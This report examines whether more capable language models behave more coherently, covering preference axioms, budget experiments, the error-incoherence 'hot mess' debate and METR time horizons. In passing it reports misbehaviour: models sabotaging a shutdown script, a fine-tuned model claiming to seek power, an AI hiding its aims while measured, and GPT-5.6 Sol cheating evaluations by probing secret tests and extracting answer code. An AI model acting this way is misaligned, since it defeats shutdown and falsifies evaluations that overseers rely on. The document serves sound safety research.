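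This suggests how reasoning can make choices coherent. Anyone who always picks the option with the highest expected winnings satisfies all four axioms, because her utility function is the amount of money. A model that correctly calculates the averages and picks the highest therefore gets coherent preferences as a by-product. No such formula exists for deciding how many parks are worth one clinic. This may explain why models look more coherent when choosing between investments than when making choices about politics or religion, much as contradictions are easier to avoid in mathematics than in everyday answers.

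Reasoning removed only some problems. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models almost always preferred known odds to unknown ones, even when the prompt gave no reason to. Elga and Gustafsson argue that such a preference makes an agent vulnerable to a money pump.

Tak and colleagues also instructed models to respond as if they felt particular emotions. A model told to feel mild fear never gambled, however good the odds, but its score on the axioms fell only slightly. Its preferences had changed a great deal but were still fairly coherent. A model can therefore satisfy the axioms each time it is tested without having one fixed goal.

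### Consistency with a budget

The clearest evidence that more capable models are more consistent comes from a test that economists also give to people. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide a budget between two accounts in 25 rounds, much like the participants in Nottingham. They ran the experiment 100 times with each model and calculated the same consistency score, where 1 means that a single utility function could explain every choice. The table shows the averages for choices about risk.

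| Model | One question at a time | All 25 questions at once | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |

In comparable experiments, people's average scores range from 0.881 to 0.980. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than people, while the two small models were roughly as consistent as people until the format changed. The same researchers note that multiple-choice questions had also lowered the score of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but did not affect GPT-4o.

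However, a model could get a perfect score without much thought by always spending half its budget on each account. The range of choices was also narrow. Andrews points out that tests with only two goods and few budgets are fairly easy to pass, and that models could easily be given much richer ones.

Although GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were consistent, they did not have a fixed set of preferences. Wang and colleagues had the four models play games such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Offering a list of possible answers instead of asking for a number significantly changed 55% of the decisions they compared. Giving a model a persona, such as an occupation or an age, changed about 36% of its decisions in the games but had no measurable effect on its consistency score. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which specialised roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially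 reduced consistency.

### Exploiting models, and the gap between beliefs and actions

Inconsistent preferences become more serious when people let models spend money for them. Andrews writes that Chadwick and colleagues showed that Dutch books and money pumps work against language models, and discussed how correcting the models' answers afterwards could reduce these weaknesses.

Even rare cycles could be costly if somebody looks for them. Qwen 3 8B's transitivity score of 0.957 means that about one in 23 of the three-portfolio groups that Buchanan and Foster scored produced a cycle. An ordinary customer would seldom come across one, but a dishonest trader with a copy of the same model could privately test thousands of combinations and then offer only the trades that exploit a cycle. This would work only if the model made the same choices when it could see its earlier trades, which can't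 be established by asking each question separately.

A model's statements may also be a poor guide to its actions. Andrews describes a 2026 study in which Yamin and colleagues asked models to estimate probabilities in decision tasks, then checked whether those estimates could explain the models' choices. Often they could not fully explain them, as when someone who thinks rain is 90% likely leaves his umbrella at home. If models don't act on the probabilities they state, they may not act on the preferences they state either. Most of the preference experiments rely on answers to questions, so they show more about what a model says it would choose than about what it does when it has a task to finish.

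### Whether coherence needs its own training

Some evidence suggests that more capable models are more coherent. Andrews cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which later models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones. The budget experiment shows a similar improvement. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, cite the results of Mazeika and colleagues as a reason to expect larger models to have more coherent goals. But they accept that even capable models remain substantially incoherent, and they expect part of the improvement to come from training that rewards consistency directly. For example, developers already train models to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail.

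Extended reasoning provides some of the best evidence that capability improves coherence, because researchers can switch it on and off in the same model. Switching it on usually makes the model's choices more coherent, and differences in training between large and small models can't explain that improvement. The result fits the example of the commuter who bets more consistently when she has time to recall more days. But size and time to think are different kinds of capability, and GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4 without it.

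Andrews proposes training models directly for coherence. A developer would generate artificial choices, record the model's answers, and calculate a penalty for any inconsistency. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee for each dollar of tickets. The forecaster who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 would have a penalty of 10 cents. If she lowered one probability to 0.5, the penalty would fall to 5 cents, so training could reward each step towards coherence. For purchases, the penalty would be the gap between the model's consistency score and 1.

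A developer could create as many of these problems as she liked, because nobody has to know whether it will rain or what the model ought to buy. She could also describe the same problem in several ways and penalise the model for changing its answer. By the theorems of de Finetti and Afriat, a penalty of zero would guarantee that the answers in the test are coherent. Andrews has not trained a model this way, but related methods have worked. In 2026 Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models to reduce one kind of inconsistency in their predictions, and it became less frequent.

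Buchanan and Foster trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to follow their utility function at two levels of risk aversion, once with β = 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) and once with β = 0.0045. Its choices closely matched both targets. A model therefore doesn't need to be very capable to choose coherently in a narrow area, although this training supplied a complete set of preferences, so the model didn't have to reconcile its own.

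A penalty for inconsistency could also have unwanted effects. A model could avoid some penalties by giving trivial answers, such as a 50% probability for every event and its opposite. Andrews warns that the choice of axioms matters, because some people may want a model to be cautious about unknown odds. Training a model to behave as if it had a complete utility function would tend to remove the preferential gaps that Thornley hopes to use to control AI systems.

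The evidence so far suggests that more capable models have more coherent preferences mostly when they can calculate the answer, as with simple gambles. Larger models are not reliably more coherent when choosing between very different things, and developers would probably have to train them to be. Even then, the result might not be an agent with a single goal. If developers tested each role separately, as Andrews recommends, a model could pass every test both as a cautious pension adviser and as a reckless trader while having a different utility function in each role.

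## Whether more capable language models behave more consistently over repeated and long tasks

A language model can give different answers to the same question, even when its role stays the same. Hägele and colleagues used this variation to test the hot mess theory, for which Sohl-Dickstein's survey had offered only people's impressions as evidence. They asked whether models' mistakes look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a series of accidents.

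### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both are always wrong by 3, but the first makes the same mistake every time and the second doesn't. Statisticians separate the two kinds of mistake with the formula

error = bias² + variance.

The error is the average squared distance between the answers and the right answer. The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer, and the variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their average. Both models have an error of 9, which comes entirely from bias in the first model and entirely from variance in the second.

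Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

The first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. A third model that answers 11 and 15 equally often has an average answer of 13, a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so it scores 4/13, or about 0.31. To score a model on many questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. For multiple-choice questions, where distance between options such as A and C has no meaning, they use a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

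A model can make far fewer mistakes and still become more error-incoherent. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.30 to 0.08, total error falls from 0.60 to 0.10, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

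In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that led models to reason longer or take more actions. In the Qwen3 family, the pattern was almost identical at every size, although the larger models were right more often. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about disconnection.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

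*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this comparison doesn't settle the matter. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. The question itself would then make the answers from longer attempts more varied, whichever model was answering.

Another experiment by Hägele and colleagues suggests that longer reasoning may not cause the variation. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong.

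The effect of size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence (the share of error due to variance rather than bias) than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models had somewhat higher error incoherence, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. The larger models made fewer mistakes on these questions too, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

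Bias also fell faster than variance as network size increased in an artificial task that resembles walking to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley. Hägele and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes to imitate a program that always steps downhill, then let each network find its own way from new starting points. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but variance made up more of their remaining error. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

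*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the small networks missed the valley floor because they lacked ability, and that this tells us almost nothing about the aims of a highly capable system. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that trends in small experimental systems often continue in much larger ones. Many measures of error do follow such trends. But every training example in this experiment pointed towards the same valley floor, so the results can't show how often a network would learn a different goal from the one its developers intended.

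### Averaging several attempts

Combining several attempts is a simple way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini attempt each of a set of difficult science questions 320 times, then averaged the probabilities the model gave each option in groups of up to 32 attempts. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, so its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.075 and error-incoherence to about 43%. With 32 attempts, error-incoherence falls to about 9%. The remaining error is mostly bias, the mistake the model makes every time, which averaging cannot remove.

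Averaging over repeated attempts is much harder when a model acts in the world. If one of 32 attempts deletes a customer's files, the other 31 can't restore them. A model can sometimes practise on a copy first, but it can't take back an email it has sent to a real person.

### The dispute over the word "coherence"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a badly chosen goal because its developers trained it to.

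According to the critique, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, they gave a technical measure the name of a much broader idea. A system competent enough to overpower humanity would score close to 1 on this measure if its rare mistakes were almost all due to variance, while a broken program that gave the same answer to every question would score close to 0. The critique also describes the results on model size as mixed at best. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest.

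One of the paper's authors accepted much of this criticism, agreeing that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author distinguished this property from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI.

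In a second, longer reply, the author apologised for the blog post, which the team had written much more hurriedly than the paper, and said they had revised it. But the author defended the paper, calling the effect of task length "extremely robust" and the effect of intelligence complex, and pointed out that greater intelligence did not consistently reduce error-incoherence.

The two sides also disagreed about an AI that hides its real aims. The critic said the paper assumes this possibility away, and told a commenter that such an AI would look friendly while anyone was measuring it. The paper's author replied that such an AI would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want, so its failures would count as bias. The critic is right about tests like these, because an AI that answered science questions honestly while it waited for a better opportunity would add nothing to the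 measured bias.

A commenter gave a better reason to think the measure matters. If training makes a system very good at achieving its aim but gives it the wrong one, it should fail in the same way each time, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If capable models fail in scattered ways, that is some evidence against this kind of failure, though the commenter thought a fair summary would call it "extremely weak evidence".

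Error-incoherence is also a poor measure of how consistently a model behaves within one attempt. A model might adopt a different wrong aim on each attempt and pursue it for hours. Its failures would vary greatly between attempts, but each attempt could do serious and well-organised harm.

### Why a mostly correct model can score as incoherent

In October 2026, Graham and colleagues found a more basic problem with the measure. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' published code.

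| Nine answers to one question | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| 8 right, 1 wrong | 1.000 |
| 1 right, 8 wrong in the same way | 0.125 |
| 4 right, 3 for one wrong option and 2 for the other | 0.997 |
| 3 for each option | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times in nine gets the worst possible score, while one that repeats the same wrong answer eight times in nine gets a very good one. When one answer is more common than the others, the score for a single question is approximately

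(share of attempts that differ from the most common answer) / (share of attempts that are wrong).

In the first row, the most common answer is right, so the one attempt that differs from it is the only wrong one. The score is (1/9) / (1/9) = 1. In the second row, one attempt differs from the most common answer and eight are wrong, so the score is (1/9) / (8/9) = 0.125.

Hägele and colleagues report similar results with other versions of the formula, but these can have the same problem. One version uses the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the truth. If a question has two options and the model picks the right one with probability p, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore p, which is also its accuracy on that question.

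This can make a better model look less coherent across a whole test. Suppose a small model attempts 100 questions nine times each. It gets 50 of them right eight times in nine and gives the same wrong answer to the other 50 every time. Of its 500 wrong attempts, 50 differ from the most common answer to the question, so its error-incoherence is 0.10. A larger model gets 75 questions right every time, gets 20 right eight times in nine, and gives the same wrong answer to the last five every time. Of its 65 wrong attempts, 20 differ from the most common answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.31. This is about three times the small model's figure, even though the larger model changes its answer less than half as often.

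Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families:

- how widely the answers spread across the options;
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree;
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer;
- how often the model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The four measures were also lower for the largest models on science questions.

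These measures also depend partly on accuracy, because a model that is always right never changes its answer. They are still a better guide to whether a more capable model will take the same position tomorrow as today, and on these tests it usually will. But they don't measure whether the remaining mistakes are more or less scattered, which is the question Hägele and colleagues studied. Graham and colleagues re-analysed the effect of size but not of reasoning length, so the finding about reasoning length, which Hägele and colleagues consider their most robust, still needs a similar check.

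### Contradictions on questions with clear answers

Even a perfectly coherent agent may answer the same question differently if the question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care about the answer. For example, Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. This apparent self-preservation largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

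They therefore wrote 175 short, unambiguous questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. One came from someone who had drunk four beers in two hours, felt fine and wanted to drive home. Another was whether it is acceptable to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the rest back to its owner. Others were about the model's own abilities and goals, or what it would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control.

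Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups so that no single agent could sincerely hold the positions of two different groups. Graham and colleagues measured the spread with entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and H is measured in nats. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If one answer contradicts the other 19, H is about 0.20, and if the answers split evenly between two positions, H is about 0.69.

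The 16 leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, which ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged only 0.06 nats. Each model gave the same answer all 20 times on between 71% and 94% of the questions. So these models seldom contradicted themselves when a question had a clear answer, although most did on at least a few.

Graham and colleagues do not claim this proves the models coherent. They designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, and many questions concern subjects on which developers train their models to take a fixed position. Twenty attempts can also miss rare contradictions. If a model contradicts itself once in 100 answers, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that 20 attempts will contain no contradiction. The sorting also depended on one model's judgement, although a second, smaller model agreed with it in 92% of cases about whether a set of answers contained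 one position or several.

Performance can vary more on harder tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and reported that it answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. Models that differ greatly in consistency could get this score. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model would need to be right about 91% of the time, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625, and it would often fail at questions it could answer. But a model that always answered the same 62.5% of questions correctly and the rest incorrectly would get the same score without varying between success and failure on any question.

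### Keeping a skill while losing consistency

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can make the model less consistent without harming its other abilities. Graham and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on a narrow subject. The average spread of these versions' answers was 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher than that of the leading models.

Most of these versions, like the one trained on facts from Hitler's biography, did as well as before on the test of school mathematics. GPT-4.1 scored 94%, and two versions trained to answer economics questions with a political slant scored 94% and 95%. The two least consistent versions lost some mathematical ability. One was trained on insecure code, and the other had learned to satisfy a stated measure of success instead of doing the task.

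Graham and colleagues also trained a variant of the insecure-code version on examples that included more reasoning. The variant scored 93% in mathematics, against 78% for the original version, and so regained nearly all of the lost ability. But its spread was still about 0.62 nats, compared with 0.89 for the original and about ten times the average for the leading models. Its remaining inconsistency is therefore hard to attribute to a general loss of ability, although a school mathematics test covers only a small part of what a model can do.

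The original insecure-code version gave seriously contradictory answers across attempts when Graham and colleagues asked it about goals its developers hadn't intended. One answer was that it always strove for "maximum power and influence". Another was that it wanted to make the world better and that doing the right thing sometimes meant breaking rules. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with a harmful goal, but a model whose descriptions of its goals vary this much may be a poor stand-in for an AI that steadily pursues a single goal.

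Graham and colleagues restored the consistency of the economics versions by mixing the slanted examples with an equal number of ordinary ones. This suggests that consistency depends partly on how varied a model's training is. But they ran only a few such trials and don't know which part of narrow training reduces consistency.

### How small errors add up

A long task tests consistency in another way, because the model has to avoid ruining its own work. If each step has an independent probability p of a fatal error, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of steps at which half of all attempts have failed is

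n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p).

A model with an error rate of 1% per step would complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At an error rate of 0.1%, a model would complete a task of about 693 steps half the time, while the model with the 1% error rate would complete that longer task only about once in 1,000 attempts. On a ten-step task the difference would be easy to overlook, because their success rates would be about 99% and 90%.

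Correcting mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If the first model still made an error on 1% of steps but repaired nine in ten of those errors before they did any harm, half of its attempts would also last about 693 steps. Hägele and colleagues similarly write that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it.

Real errors are not independent. A programmer who misunderstands the assignment at the start may make a hundred mistakes as a result. Software tests can also catch many unrelated mistakes at once. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how reliability and task length are related, and can't predict exactly when a particular model will fail.

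### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon may take much less than an hour to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

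METR soon began to run out of tasks that were long enough. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. If a model completes nearly every task, small changes in its few failures can greatly change the estimate.

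In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title states its two main conclusions. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and, citing the news site The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. But Faisal adds that the models still did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

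If errors are independent, increasing a model's horizon from 320 minutes to 40 hours would reduce its chance of failing during each hour's worth of human work from about 12% to about 1.7%. The model would still complete a month of such work, or 160 hours, only about 6% of the time.

Success on METR's tasks may also overstate how reliable models are in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a program can grade, whereas real research is messier. He points to OpenAI's internal data on the length of tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. That length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. Requiring a higher success rate does not by itself explain the slower growth. It shortens the horizon, so that with independent errors the horizon for 80% success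 is about a third of the horizon for 50%, but both would still grow at the same rate.

### What finishing a long task shows about goals

One reader of the original critique found it absurd to suggest that more capable agents might be less coherent while AI companies were competing to extend the task horizons that METR measures. An author replied that longer horizons show that models fail less often on tasks of a given length, but not whether the remaining failures come from bias or variance.

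Longer horizons count against the broadest version of the hot mess theory. To complete a week's worth of programming, a model has to take hundreds of actions toward one result, remember what it has already done and recover from mistakes. A system that kept abandoning its task would rarely finish. The growth in horizons is therefore good evidence that absolute coherence increases with capability, but it is weaker evidence about relative coherence, because a model can succeed after trying and discarding a dozen wasteful approaches.

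Completing long tasks is even weaker evidence that a model has a single goal that lasts from one task to the next. A model that completes a long task has pursued a goal that somebody gave it, and another user can give it the opposite goal an hour later. Its persistence doesn't show what it would do without instructions. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult long tasks, but stated that its summary did not attempt to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's aims and behaviour fit what people intend.

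Cheating comes closer to showing a goal that nobody assigned. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

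Such cheating takes skill and has a recognisable purpose, to get a high score without doing the work as instructed. It resembles the failure that Hägele and colleagues expect to become more important as models improve. They distinguish bias that comes from a model's failure to pursue its training objective from bias that comes from the difference between that objective and what the developers wanted. If greater capability removes variance and the first kind of bias, most of the remaining error will be of the second kind, and a highly capable model could very consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

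GPT-5.6 Sol may cheat only in tests that resemble its training, so METR's observations don't establish that it has a lasting desire for high scores. METR also believes the prompts in its testing software can affect how often a model cheats. If a different instruction is enough to make a model work honestly, its cheating reflects its response to a particular situation more than a goal it would pursue everywhere.
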